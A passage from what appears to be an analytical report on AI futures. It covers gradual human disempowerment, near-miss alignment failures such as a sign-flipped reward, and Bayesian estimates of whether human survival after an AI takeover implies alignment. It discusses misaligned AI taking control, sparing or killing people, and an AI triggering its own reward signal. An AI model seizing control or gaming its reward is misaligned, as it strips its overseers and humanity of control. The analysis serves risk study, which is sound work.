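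People could ask the state to share out the profits, but they would then depend on the state for income just as it stopped depending on them for taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from one system to another. Firms could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, then use the new laws to become even wealthier.

In the milder outcome, called relative disempowerment, people keep considerable wealth and may well be richer than today, but almost all economic activity serves purposes that have nothing to do with them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs in an immensely wealthy economy. The two outcomes are not far apart. Suppose people's total income doubles while the economy grows a thousandfold. Their share falls to 0.2% of what it was, but they can buy twice as much if prices stay the same. If AIs then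 bid up the price of land and energy tenfold, people can afford only a fifth as much of either as before.

Recovering from this kind of near miss would be hard. Even the most brutal regimes of the past needed people to run them, which gave people some influence and helped bring down regimes that failed to meet basic needs. A general strike would achieve nothing if nobody needed the workers. People would therefore have to act while they still had influence, but they might see little reason to, because their lives could be improving for much of that time. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AIs' share of GDP, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and building AIs that represent people's interests. They admit that limits on AI influence will probably only delay the problem, since countries that adopt them may fall behind others, and that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan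 for preventing it.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts like this include only the feedback that makes things worse. They show society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although people have often resisted new technologies or changed their course. People also react to what they expect. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and the expectation of advanced AI might similarly cause upheaval before the AI arrives. This is a good reason to doubt that society would slide steadily towards catastrophe, but a weaker reason to expect people to prevent it. Jedlička claims only that more futures are possible than these scenarios allow for.

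*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad. It argues that people are selfish and often incompetent, so an aligned AI might make better decisions and even give them more effective control over their situation. It also suggests that people could deal with problems as they emerge, and guesses that gradual disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

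Other critics expect shareholders, board members and officials to have honest AI advisers who would warn them that they were losing control. Some people would then keep their power, though perhaps very few. Defenders of the argument reply that institutions will build most AIs, and that once institutions no longer need people, they will serve them much less faithfully than they seem to now. Giving everyone shares might not protect their power either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Society as a whole benefited from that change, but this offers limited comfort about AI because the entrepreneurs who gained power were human.

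Much of this disagreement comes from different meanings of "aligned". An AI that does what its owner wants will help the owner compete, which may speed up gradual disempowerment. A fully aligned AI, which cares about what people in general would want on reflection, would have a reason to warn them and help them keep their influence. Gradual disempowerment is therefore a serious objection to relying on the first kind of alignment, but a much weaker one to full alignment.

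### When concern is worse than indifference

In many of these futures, people would probably still rather be alive than dead. But Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, argues that some near misses could be much worse than extinction. An AI with slightly wrong goals for minds may create an astronomical number of them, while a paperclip maximiser has little reason to create anything that feels. In one of his examples, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so the creatures suffer from something like severe depression or anxiety. This is a near miss because human concerns still shape the outcome, even though the creatures needn't be human and the people who asked for them needn't survive.

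In Tomasik's most extreme example, an AI contains a perfect representation of human values, $V$, but a single wrong sign makes it maximise $-V$. It then brings about the worst future it can by human standards. The more accurately people specified their values, the worse this future will be. Tomasik calls this a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic.

OpenAI researchers once made a similar mistake on a very small scale. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), they trained a language model to continue excerpts from books in a positive and happy way. The rewards came from a reward model trained on people's choices among four continuations at a time. A penalty discouraged the language model from moving too far from its original way of writing, which kept the text readable. In theory, the ideal result gives a continuation $y$ of an excerpt $x$ the probability

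$$\pi(y|x) \propto \rho(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\rho$ is the original language model, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. During one reorganisation of the code, a bug flipped the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, and the combined effect was a model that sought low rewards while still writing natural language. In terms of the formula, $r$ had become $-r$ but $\rho$ was still in place. The instructions told people to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocent the excerpt. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

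This episode supports part of Tomasik's argument. A cruder system would have produced gibberish, and the model could produce "maximally bad output" only because people had taught it how to write and what they most disliked. But a reversed sign is one of the easiest errors to notice. Anyone who read a few lines would have known something was wrong, and the researchers suggest letting anyone who rates the text stop the training. A slightly mistaken idea of happiness would be much harder to detect.

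### Keeping away from the worst outcomes

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an Arbital page last edited in 2017, Yudkowsky proposes guarding against such errors by keeping an AI's design far from any design that would lead to a fate worse than death. A hyperexistential risk is the risk of such a fate, which he defines as any outcome worse than an AI that quickly kills everyone and makes paperclips. An AI that maximises $V$ is too close, because adding a minus sign would make it maximise $-V$. It may also be open to extortion, since an enemy who knows what it values also knows the most effective threat to make.

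A decoy might seem to solve the problem. Developers could make the AI believe that the worst thing in the world, far worse than any suffering, is a piece of paper with a certain meaningless code on it. If the sign flipped, the AI would fill the universe with this paper, which would be no worse than filling it with paperclips. Yudkowsky expects this to fail. The AI would realise that the only reason anyone would ever make the paper was that it dreaded the paper, so it would leave the dread out when it designed its successor. (A decoy that occasionally turned up by itself might last longer, provided that the AI gave it little weight.)

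His preferred solution is an AI for limited tasks that never represents all human values, and especially not the things people consider worse than death. Its trainers could give death and everything worse the same label, "bad". If its goals were reversed, so that it pursued what it was trained to avoid, it would have no way to pick out anything worse than turning the world into paperclips.

This advice is hard to reconcile with current methods. Language models have learned in detail what people fear and hate, and developers rely on that knowledge to keep the models harmless. Indirect specification also requires an AI to find out what people want, whereas Yudkowsky concludes that an early AI should not try to infer human values in general. Developers can't keep this knowledge out of an AI, and although they might still keep it from shaping the AI's goals, nobody can yet guarantee that.

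### How likely are these errors, and how much does suffering count?

Yudkowsky also argues that we shouldn't expect such outcomes, because most simple goals would lead an AI to rearrange the universe in a way that merely kills people, and only a very particular goal would make it seek out something worse. The worst futures are therefore a narrow target too. He still wants to avoid even a tiny chance of them because they are so bad. Their narrowness is also less reassuring because developers are aiming for human values, and the worst outcomes are, by at least one measure, close to that target.

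Tomasik is not sure that near misses would cause more suffering than wide misses overall. A near-miss AI might have learned enough from people to avoid causing the most extreme agony, while nothing in a paperclip maximiser's goal would stop it from simulating creatures in agony if the simulations were useful for its work. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand consciousness and create far less of it than people would. He worries that a few possible errors, such as a reversed sign, could be terrible enough to outweigh these reasons for doubt even if they are very unlikely.

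He compares the effect of alignment research to the Laffer curve in economics, where governments collect no revenue at a tax rate of 0% or 100%, and the most at some rate in between. A near miss wouldn't happen with no alignment research, because AIs wouldn't come close enough to human values, or with perfect research, because they wouldn't miss. In between, the risk rises to a peak and then falls, so more research could either increase or reduce it.

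A made-up example shows what this implies. Suppose that developers get an AI to care about minds at all with probability $q$, and that if they do, they get the details right with the same probability:

| $q$ | Wide miss | Near miss | Full alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% | 81% |

Progress from the first row to the second makes a near miss almost three times as likely, but full alignment 25 times as likely. On a scale where a wide miss is 0 and full alignment is 100, someone who thinks a near miss is as bad as full alignment is good would count it as −100 and give the three rows expected values of −8, 0 and 72. For this person, both steps down the table are improvements, although progress that stopped at 25% would be slightly worse than the first row, at −12.5. Someone who counts a near miss as −1,000 would give the rows −89,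 −225 and −9. They would consider the first half of the progress harmful and would prefer a certain wide miss to any of the three rows. Tomasik suggests that people who worry about near misses should study how to avoid them, instead of trying to increase or reduce alignment research overall.

The typical near miss may not be nearly as bad as −1,000, or even worse than extinction. For a reversed sign, the result depends heavily on whether someone mainly wants to prevent suffering or to create happiness. Suppose that by default the future will contain a fraction $s$ of all the suffering that could exist. Giving an AI a concern about suffering reduces this to zero, except that with probability $p$ the sign flips and the AI creates as much suffering as possible. The expected amount is then $p$, so the concern does harm whenever

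$$p > s$$

Tomasik suggests that $s$ could be one in a million, in which case even a very small probability of a reversed sign would be too large. He calls the calculation simplistic and draws no firm conclusion from it. Someone who cares only about creating happiness has almost nothing to lose, because the default future contains very little of the happiness that could exist.

Most people care about both reaching a good future and avoiding a terrible one. If full alignment has a probability of only 1%, a reversed sign (an AI that pursues the opposite of human values) has a probability of one in a million, and every other outcome counts as zero, then a guaranteed wide miss would be the better choice only if the worst future were more than 10,000 times as bad as the best one is good.

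## If people survive, have most other human values probably survived too?

How much we should worry about bad kinds of survival depends partly on how likely they are compared with the good kind. Suppose superintelligence arrived centuries ago and people are still alive. They might live in a fully aligned world, or under an AI that keeps them alive but denies them freedom, novelty or something else they need. Unless the AI has edited their minds, they could tell which by looking around. People today can't, but the answer affects what they should work on. If other human values nearly always survive when people do, preventing extinction is most of the work.

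### A dispute about survivors

The forum post *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future* discusses whether a future without extinction would be a utopia or a dystopia by default. One commenter expected a single, almost aligned AI to dominate and create large amounts of suffering. Another was surprised that anyone would think AI is more likely to be misaligned than aligned if people survive.

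This second commenter, the optimist of the exchange, thought failed alignment typically happens in one of two ways. The AI might optimise a proxy, for instance by triggering its own reward signal instead of doing what the person with the reward button asked. "Person" is complicated to specify, so the proxy probably wouldn't require people to exist. Or a "daemon", a process inside the AI with its own goals, might take over, and those goals would probably be completely alien. Either way, the result is usually a universe without people.

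The pessimist replied that these failures kill everyone, so they aren't evidence about what to expect if people survive. But the optimist's argument relied on the failures being that deadly. If failures nearly always kill everyone and full alignment doesn't, then people who survive probably do so because of full alignment, as long as full alignment isn't too rare.

The pessimistic side pictured alignment as "a tiny target to hit", surrounded by near misses that keep people alive but lock them out of some important value. They argued that losing one or two values could be enough to make life bad, and asked why an AI that had learned enough to keep people alive should have more than a 50% chance of getting the rest right. By the end of the exchange, the disagreement had been traced to the pessimistic side's view that full alignment is extremely unlikely, while there is plenty of room for partial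 alignment that doesn't kill everyone.

### The calculation

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Let $a$ be the probability of full alignment, and let $s$ be the probability that people survive without it. If people always survive under full alignment, as the optimist assumes, then

$$P(\text{full alignment} \mid \text{survival}) = \frac{a}{a + (1-a)\,s}$$

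Suppose full alignment has a 20% chance and people survive 5% of failures. Out of 100 possible worlds, 20 are fully aligned, and people survive in 4 of the other 80. People therefore survive in 24 worlds, and 20 of those, or about 83%, are fully aligned.

Now suppose full alignment has only a 1% chance but people survive 20% of failures. One world in 100 is fully aligned, and people survive in about 20 of the other 99. Survival now implies only about a 5% chance of full alignment. Both sides can therefore accept the theorem and still disagree, because they put different numbers into it. The table gives the probability of full alignment after survival for a wider range:

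| Chance of full alignment | 5% survive failure | 20% survive failure | 75% survive failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 5% | 1% |
| 20% | 83% | 56% | 25% |
| 50% | 95% | 83% | 57% |

If people survive a fraction $s$ of alignment failures, then learning that they survived multiplies the odds of full alignment by $1/s$. That is a factor of 20 if $s$ is 5%, but only 1.33 if it is 75%. So the more likely we think people are to survive a failure, the less we can infer from their survival about whether alignment succeeded.

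Someone can therefore be pessimistic about AI in general without taking the pessimistic side of the exchange. *The Problem*, a statement from MIRI, calls human extinction the default outcome if governments don't halt development. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, consider even a terrarium of happy humans a narrow and unlikely outcome. Someone who agreed with both might give full alignment a 1% chance and survival without it a 1% chance. They would think disaster almost certain, but would still give humanity, if it survived, about a 50% chance of living in a fully aligned world.

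### How often would people survive a failure?

In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance of extinction after an AI takeover, which implies that people would survive about 75% of takeovers. The value of $s$ could be higher, because it also covers cases where an imperfectly aligned AI never takes over, and people would probably live in those cases. But if $s$ is roughly 75% and full alignment has a 20% chance, learning that people survived would raise the chance of full alignment only to 25%.

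A reader who replied to those notes was much less hopeful. The reader gave about a 1% chance that a misaligned AI would care enough to keep people alive, another 1% that people would survive through trade with humans in other branches of the universe who had solved alignment, and perhaps 5–10% that they would survive through deals with aliens. If $s$ is about 10%, the same 20% chance of full alignment rises to 71% given that people survive. If people survived a failure, it would then most likely be because of deals with aliens rather than anything the AI had learned from people.

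The figure also depends on how long after a takeover we check. Soon afterward, an AI may still need human workers. If people survive the first year in 90% of failures, their survival to the end of that year raises the probability of full alignment only from 20% to 22%. Survival after three centuries is better evidence, because by then the AI has had time to replace human workers.

How many people died matters too, since a fully aligned AI would hardly kill anyone. Suppose full alignment had a 20% chance to begin with, and that some people survive 75% of failures but nearly everyone survives only 25% of them. A few survivors could then put their chance of living under a fully aligned AI at 25% at most, whereas people who had seen almost no deaths could put theirs at 50%. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, partly because people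 would fight back instead of passively letting an industrial expansion kill them. If he is right, learning that few people died adds little to learning that anyone survived.

### Effort changes both numbers

The chance of full alignment can change with effort. Greenblatt, quoted in Transformer, wrote that risk seems "very elastic to how much people try". But more effort can also change how often people survive a failure.

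Take the earlier example in which developers have the same chance $q$ of getting an AI to care at all and of then getting the details right. If people survive only when the AI cares about them, full alignment has probability $q^2$ and survivable failure $q(1-q)$, so

$$P(\text{full alignment} \mid \text{survival}) = \frac{q^2}{q^2 + q(1-q)} = q$$

So progress from 10% to 50% makes survivable failures more common, but it also raises survivors' chance of living in a fully aligned world from 10% to 50%.

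Effort that goes only into preventing deaths can instead lower the share of surviving worlds that are fully aligned. In the earlier example of 100 worlds, 20 are fully aligned, 4 are survivable failures and 76 are lethal. Testing might catch 90% of the lethal cases before anyone deploys the AI. People would then survive in about 92 worlds, whether developers repaired those AIs completely or only trained them not to kill anyone. With complete repair, about 96% of the surviving worlds would be fully aligned, compared with only about 22% if the AIs were just trained not to kill.

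The shallow repair would still be well worth making if the survivors' lives were worth living, since it saves humanity in 68 worlds out of 100. But it weakens the optimist's inference, which depends on failures being lethal. It is also probably the easier repair, because developers can tell whether an AI's plan kills people more easily than they can judge whether it would leave survivors with lives they'd endorse after long reflection.

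### Surviving without an aligned superintelligence

The formula also leaves out a third way to survive. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* suggests that people might get many of the benefits of superintelligence from large numbers of fast AIs only somewhat smarter than humans, without building an agent that could take over. People could then survive without either full alignment or a misaligned AI that spares them.

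Suppose this has a 30% chance, full alignment has a 20% chance, and a misaligned AI takes control in the remaining 50%, with people surviving 5% of the time. The probability of full alignment given survival is now

$$\frac{0.20}{0.20 + 0.30 + 0.025} \approx 38\%$$

But in about 95% of the surviving worlds, people have either an aligned AI or control of their own affairs. Survival can be poor evidence of full alignment and good evidence that people still have a say in their future. (Having a say doesn't guarantee that they use it well. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill puts humanity's chance of surviving this century above 80% but expects the future to be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one.)

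Some writers build other values into the word "survival". Svarc, in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, discusses an argument for AI risk whose proponents call the objections they consider "survival stories". In that discussion, AI "destroys humanity" if it is to some real extent responsible for extinction, near-extinction or a loss of autonomy, where people can no longer make meaningful choices. By that definition, anyone who escapes destruction has kept some autonomy. In this report, survival means only staying alive, so we need some other reason to expect survivors to keep their autonomy.

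### Do values come together?

So far, everything short of full alignment has counted as a single kind of failure. To see why keeping one value might be evidence about the others, suppose that people have ten values, one of which is survival, and that an AI keeps each with probability 0.9. If the values are independent, the chance that it keeps all ten is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

If one cause governs them all, so that the AI gets either every value or none, the chance is 90%.

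Survivors already know that the AI kept one of the ten values. If the values are independent and each has a 90% chance, survival is no evidence about the other nine, which have a 39% chance of all being intact. If a single cause determines all ten, the other nine are certain to be intact too. The difference is greater if each value has only a 10% chance. Survivors would then have all the others once in a billion times if the values were independent, and every time if they had one cause. So how closely the values are linked can matter more than how easily an AI acquires any one of them.

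Even an imperfect link between values can make a large difference. Suppose half of all developers are skilled and have a 99% chance of instilling each value, while the other half are clumsy and have a 10% chance. On average, each value then has about a 55% chance of being instilled. If there were ten values, one of them human survival, and each had that chance independently, people who survived would have the other nine only 0.4% of the time. With the two kinds of developer, they would have them 83% of the time, because survival is strong evidence that the developer was skilled.

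This result depends on skilled developers being fairly common. If only one developer in 100 is skilled, the 83% falls to 8%, because in most cases where people survive, a clumsy developer got lucky. The disagreement about how likely full alignment is therefore becomes a disagreement about how common skilled developers are.

Emergent misalignment, in which a language model's values go wrong together, suggests that those values are linked. But it doesn't imply that an AI that reliably spares people will also have the rest of human values. There are three more specific arguments that it would.

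### Engineers who get nearly everything right

Yudkowsky and Soares argue against expecting an AI that lacks only novelty. In their argument, the same skill that lets engineers instil the first nine values also lets them keep control of the AI until they can add novelty, the tenth.

The argument is persuasive if the engineers know that a value is missing. It is weaker if they don't, because they would have no reason to hold the AI back. For example, an AI that treats the feeling of friendship as friendship might pass every test its engineers thought of. Instilling values in an AI and restraining it may also be different skills, as they are for parents raising children. A company in a race might have both skills and still not wait.

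More importantly, the argument covers only near misses very close to the target. Engineers need great skill to build an AI that shares nine out of ten human values, but it may not take much to build one that avoids killing people and cares about nothing else they value. The argument therefore makes it less likely that survivors lose only novelty, but does little to rule out that they keep almost nothing they value besides their lives.

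### What an AI must understand to spare people

Human survival and the survival of other values may also have another common cause, because "person" is, as the optimist remarks, a complicated concept. To keep people alive, an AI has to distinguish them from statues, recordings and anything else that resembles a person, and keep doing so while it optimises hard. In learning to do this, it might also learn much of what people value.

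The reader who replied to the Redwood Research notes similarly argues that many things would have to go right for an AI to care about people in themselves, and for that care to withstand optimisation by a superintelligence. The reader thinks developers who managed this would have prevented a takeover as well. If an AI with a few human-related goals does take over, the reader expects it almost always to simulate low-fidelity humans who praise its work around the clock. Those simulations wouldn't count as survivors here.

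But recognising a living human requires much less knowledge than judging what makes a human life good. A zookeeper can identify a gorilla from a blood sample without knowing what gorillas enjoy. The task is even easier if the AI only has to avoid killing the particular people alive when it takes over. It needs a better concept of a person to decide who counts as one in later generations, but even then a biological test might be enough.

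The same reader describes an AI that would keep people alive but give them little else. It loses 1 point for every person it kills, gains 10 for every star it gives to people, and gains 1,000 for every star it uses itself. It would lose eight billion points by killing eight billion people, so it would give up as many as eight million stars to keep them alive. But it would never give people a star they didn't need to survive, because it would end up with 990 fewer points than if it used the star itself. The reader allows that people might still be happy, but they would have no share in the rest of the universe. The reader thinks a misaligned AI is very unlikely to care about people in this way, so the example shows only that survival doesn't logically require the other values.

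### Inheriting everything by deferring

An AI that aims to give people what they want on reflection, and understands this goal correctly, inherits all their values, including those nobody has thought to list. This is the strongest argument that human survival and the survival of other human values have a common cause.

It also shows how people could survive a failure. An AI with a slightly wrong idea of deference might satisfy people's momentary wishes and ignore their considered ones. It would usually keep them alive, since few people wish to die. If developers mostly try to build deferential AIs, their attempts may produce both full alignment and many of the survivable failures, so the method could raise the chance of each.

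The outcome also depends on whom the AI defers to. According to the post that started the forum exchange, the combined preferences of many people now steer society, and these are more moderate and more reliably benevolent than a random individual's. AI might instead let a single sociopath decide what happens. An AI that deferred perfectly to that person would preserve all of the sociopath's values, and everyone else would live on whatever terms the sociopath chose.

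### Why survival might come alone

Human survival would bring other human values with it only if they all depended on the same thing, and there are good reasons to think they often wouldn't. An AI might spare people because somebody pays it to, or because it has no use for what they need, without having learned anything about human values. In the forum discussion, another commenter expects ruthless competition to eliminate humans unless some constraint on AIs prevents it, and sees little point in reasoning further without guessing what that constraint would be. A constraint against causing extinction might not prevent boredom or protect freedom.

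Keeping people alive would also take very few of an AI's resources, but so would giving them much of what else they value. If people had a thousand times as much energy as their bodies need, for homes, travel, music and whatever else they wanted, they would use only about two parts in a trillion of the Sun's output. An AI willing to give up enough for people to survive might well give up this much too if it cared how they lived. Giving people a share of the galaxies would require the AI to give up far more, and giving them real control over its decisions might too, so survivors are most likely to lack those things.

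Outside buyers might also want more than bare survival. Someone who pays an AI to keep people alive out of concern for them would presumably want them to have good lives, and could add that to the deal. A buyer who wants human specimens or information about human history would not have that reason to ask for good lives. So if people survive through trade, that is some evidence about the buyer's values but hardly any about the AI's.

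### All the other values, or most of them?

The pessimist in the exchange doubted that survivors would have "all/most" of their other values, but "all" and "most" are very different claims. If an AI keeps each value independently with probability 0.9, survivors have a 39% chance of keeping all nine other values and a 99.9% chance of keeping at least five. The 39% is the relevant figure for someone who thinks that losing one value would ruin everything. If the values add up, so that a world missing two of them is worse but not ruined, the 99.9% is much closer to the relevant figure.

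The same distinction changes how we should read the 5% from the calculation. It is the chance that survivors have full alignment, so the other 95% includes every survivable failure, from a comfortable world with too little novelty to a bare enclosure. Let $k$ be the share of survivable failures in which people keep most of what they value. Then

$$P(\text{most values kept} \mid \text{survival}) = 0.05 + 0.95\,k$$

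If $k$ is a tenth, the chance is about 14%. If it is a half, the chance is about 52%, even though full alignment started with only a 1% chance.

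## How good would a future be in which people survive and are content?

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that people could survive the arrival of superintelligence, keep their freedom and like their lives, yet still lose most of the value within humanity's reach, perhaps without ever noticing. Most people would call such a future a success. It could come about even if no AI misbehaved, because an AI that did exactly what people asked could build it.

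### Measuring a future by a gamble

To say that one future is a tenth as good as another, we need a scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill set extinction, in which humanity dies out and leaves no morally valuable successor, at 0. They set the best feasible future at 1. This is the future humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of what could happen. The value of any other future $F$ is then the probability $p$ that makes these two equally good:

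$$F \text{ for certain} \;\sim\; \text{the best feasible future with probability } p,\ \text{otherwise extinction}$$

Someone who thinks $F$ is as good as a 30% chance of the best future and a 70% chance of extinction gives it a value of 0.3. A mostly-great future has a value above 0.5, and a near-best future, or "eutopia", has a value above 0.9. The thresholds are only for convenience, since going from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth as much as going from 0.45 to 0.55.

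On this scale, if a future that sounds wonderful is worth less than 0.5, we should hope instead for a coin toss between the best future and extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this isn't intuitive. They also distinguish hoping for the gamble from choosing it, because someone can think the gamble is better and still think it wrong to take such risks with other people's lives.

### What could be wrong with a common-sense utopia?

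Their test case is a "common-sense utopia". In it, a hundred billion wonderfully happy people live on Earth or beyond it. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and can choose among many cultures. Science advances safely, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer.

This society might be far too small. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so if value grows in proportion to the number of flourishing lives, even a civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value. Nobody in it would feel the loss, because the missing lives would be those of people who never exist.

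Such a future might also treat digital minds badly without making them suffer. If people own these minds like any other software, the minds may be much worse off than they could have been. If switching one off kills it, there may be death on an enormous scale. But giving them full rights, including votes, could also be a disaster, at least if human values are especially important, because digital minds could multiply quickly and outvote everyone else.

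People could be wrong about what makes a life go well. Philosophers disagree about whether it is pleasant experience, getting what one wants, or a list of goods such as knowledge and friendship. At present this disagreement matters little, because health, money and education help on all three accounts. A civilisation that can design new kinds of mind would have to choose between them. It might create beings in permanent bliss who know nothing and love nobody, or beings with rich and varied lives but far less bliss, and one of these may be a terrible waste.

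The first settlers of other star systems could also make mistakes that nobody can reverse. If they keep whatever they reach first, a few people may end up owning nearly everything. Dividing space equally would avoid this, but some people would squander the galaxies they received. Some environmentalists would prefer to leave most of space untouched. People who think a planet of flourishing lives is better than bare rock would consider that an enormous loss.

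These examples come from moral views that contradict one another, so no single future could contain all the flaws. But they show that there may be no safe choice acceptable to every reasonable view. History makes the worry more credible. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or similar wrongs, and often even the victims didn't see them as wrong. On many moral views, a catastrophe is happening today, whether it is the deaths of millions of children from preventable diseases, the more than 70 million abortions a year, or the treatment of tens of billions of animals in factory farms.

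### Value as a product of factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may come from multiplying several fairly independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. In a footnote to Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, they give the scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is 0.021, almost entirely because of the third score.

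In their toy model, each of $N$ factors is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The expected average of the factors is 0.5 for any $N$, but their expected product is $2^{-N}$. With five factors, the expected product is about 0.03, and a future at the 75th percentile reaches only 0.034. A future at the 99.9th percentile, which they treat as the best feasible one, reaches 0.48.

A mostly-great future would therefore need a product of at least 0.24. Only about 1.5% of futures in the model achieve this, but that figure depends heavily on how the factors combine and whether they vary together:

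| Five factors between 0 and 1 | Share of futures at least half as good as the 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|
| Multiplied, independent | 1.5% |
| Multiplied, all five always equal | 13% |
| Averaged, independent | 69% |

The model is a good way to explain what "no easy eutopia" means, but weak evidence that it is true. As with the fragility of value, most of the conclusion comes from the decision to multiply the numbers. The model may also be too optimistic in one respect, because a product of positive numbers can't represent a future worse than extinction.

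### Views that are hard to satisfy

Moorhouse and MacAskill make a more systematic argument in the same essay by examining which moral views would make a mostly-great future easy to reach. They call a view "fussy" if it implies that mostly-great futures are very unlikely (less than 1%, say), assuming that people survive but try no harder than today to bring about the best outcomes. They call all other views "easygoing", and conclude that most plausible views are fussy, for different reasons.

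**Views without a ceiling.** On one kind of view, value rises in proportion to the resources that people use well, with no upper limit. Reaching even half the best feasible value requires using most of the reachable galaxies. People also have to use them in nearly the best way, because the best use of a galaxy is probably far better than almost all others. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite a survey in which over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about minds that nobody has built. But the argument only requires that most uses of a galaxy be less than half as good as the best one, which isn't a very demanding claim.

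A common-sense utopia would not be close to the best achievable future just because the value of the whole universe levels off towards a ceiling. The universe is probably so large, and contains so many other civilisations, that humanity can change its total value only slightly. Over such a small range, any smooth curve is almost straight, so in practice this view has nearly the same implications as one without a ceiling.

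The ceiling therefore has to apply to the difference humanity makes, and be low enough for us to get near it. It then matters how the view combines good and bad. Suppose $x$ star systems full of good things are worth

$$f(x) = 1 - 2^{-x}$$

so that a common-sense utopia around one star is worth 0.5, and a universe full of good things is worth almost exactly 1. Now suppose that bad things fill a single star system somewhere in that universe. If the view values good and bad separately by the same formula, the total is about $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, and one bad system among all those galaxies has cost half the value. This view is fussy about eliminating bad things.

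If the view instead subtracts the bad from the good before applying the formula, the total stays at almost 1. This view is easygoing, but it has strange implications of its own. A future with a million galaxies of misery and a million galaxies of equally weighty happiness would be worth 0, the same as extinction, but adding one common-sense utopia around one star would make it mostly great.

That is odd, but it seems a weak reason to stop thinking that a common-sense utopia is nearly as good as things need to be. People have some idea what it would be like for everyone to be free and happy, and their intuitions about that are probably more reliable than their intuitions about a million galaxies of misery. Moorhouse and MacAskill show that easygoing views are hard to turn into a formula, but that doesn't show they are false.

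### Could people agree on the target?

People may still hit a narrow target, as the comparison with aircraft showed. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people might aim for a mostly-great future and reach it. The simplest way would be for most people with power to discover what makes a future good and want to bring it about. Even a dictator might then create a good future, and several readers of early drafts believed this.

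Moorhouse and MacAskill think such wide agreement is unlikely. People already agree that health and wealth are good, but these help with almost any goal, so the agreement may end once everyone has plenty of both. They compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who each walk ten metres from the same spot are still close together, but after a hundred miles they could be very far apart. Moral progress so far is not very reassuring either, because we would probably approve of whatever values we had grown up with.

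Superintelligent advisers could correct people's errors of fact and reasoning. But people might choose advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do, or ignore conclusions they dislike. Great wealth would not necessarily make people altruistic either. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return.

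If there is an objective moral truth, most people might find it so alien that they wouldn't act on it even if they learned it. If there isn't, there is little reason to expect everyone to reach the same values on reflection. Even two people who care only about happiness might disagree about which experiences are best and what sort of brain produces them most efficiently.

### Trade and threats

Agreement among a minority might be enough for a good future if they can trade with the majority. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, while a few want to create as much happiness as possible everywhere. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the minority all the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups can also share resources. If one values bliss and another wisdom, they might create beings with plenty of both.

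Trade works much less well between groups that each want every galaxy for a very specific purpose. Superficially similar groups may even have less to offer each other than groups that differ more. For example, two people who think worship is supremely important but worship different gods may find it easier to make a deal with an environmentalist than with each other. If the best moral view sets no upper limit on value, its supporters may therefore get little more than the share of resources they started with.

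Threats could reverse the gains. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her what she wants. Whether he pays or not, he may think the world worse than it would have been without her. If people carry out such threats with only 1% of all resources, but the harm per unit counts a hundred times as much as the good that others create, the total is

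$$0.99 - 0.01 \times 100 = -0.01$$

The future is then slightly worse than nothing, even though 99% of its resources go to good ends. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied threats in depth, and they note that researchers are reluctant to publish about them because learning about threats may make them more likely. That leaves a large gap in the case for optimism about trade.

Concentrated power is another danger, because a small ruling group is less likely to include anyone with the right moral view, and if nobody in the group holds that view, nobody can trade on its behalf. The essay is still more hopeful than the idea of a narrow target suggests. MacAskill had earlier put the expected value of the future, given survival, below 1% of what it might be. These arguments moved him closer to 10%, and after further analysis he settled on 5–10%.

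### Is the best feasible future the right yardstick?

A future with only a tiny fraction of the value of the best possible one can still be wonderful in absolute terms, as Moorhouse and MacAskill agree. The hundred billion people in the common-sense utopia are no less happy because somebody could have filled other galaxies. But Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale can hide differences that matter a great deal to the people concerned. If value has no ceiling and 20 billion galaxies are within reach, a paradise on Earth and a bare enclosure on Earth both score almost exactly 0. The scale is therefore not much use to someone who wants to know whether survivors would keep what they value.

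The scale also depends on contested assumptions about value. It requires that, for any two futures or gambles, either one is better or both are equally good, which Forethought calls "a very substantive assumption". If someone cannot say whether a small, contemplative society is better than a vast, blissful one, or by how much, the probability $p$ may not exist for them.

Even people who accept the scale can disagree sharply about what to do. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two options:

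| | Best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Ambitious option | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

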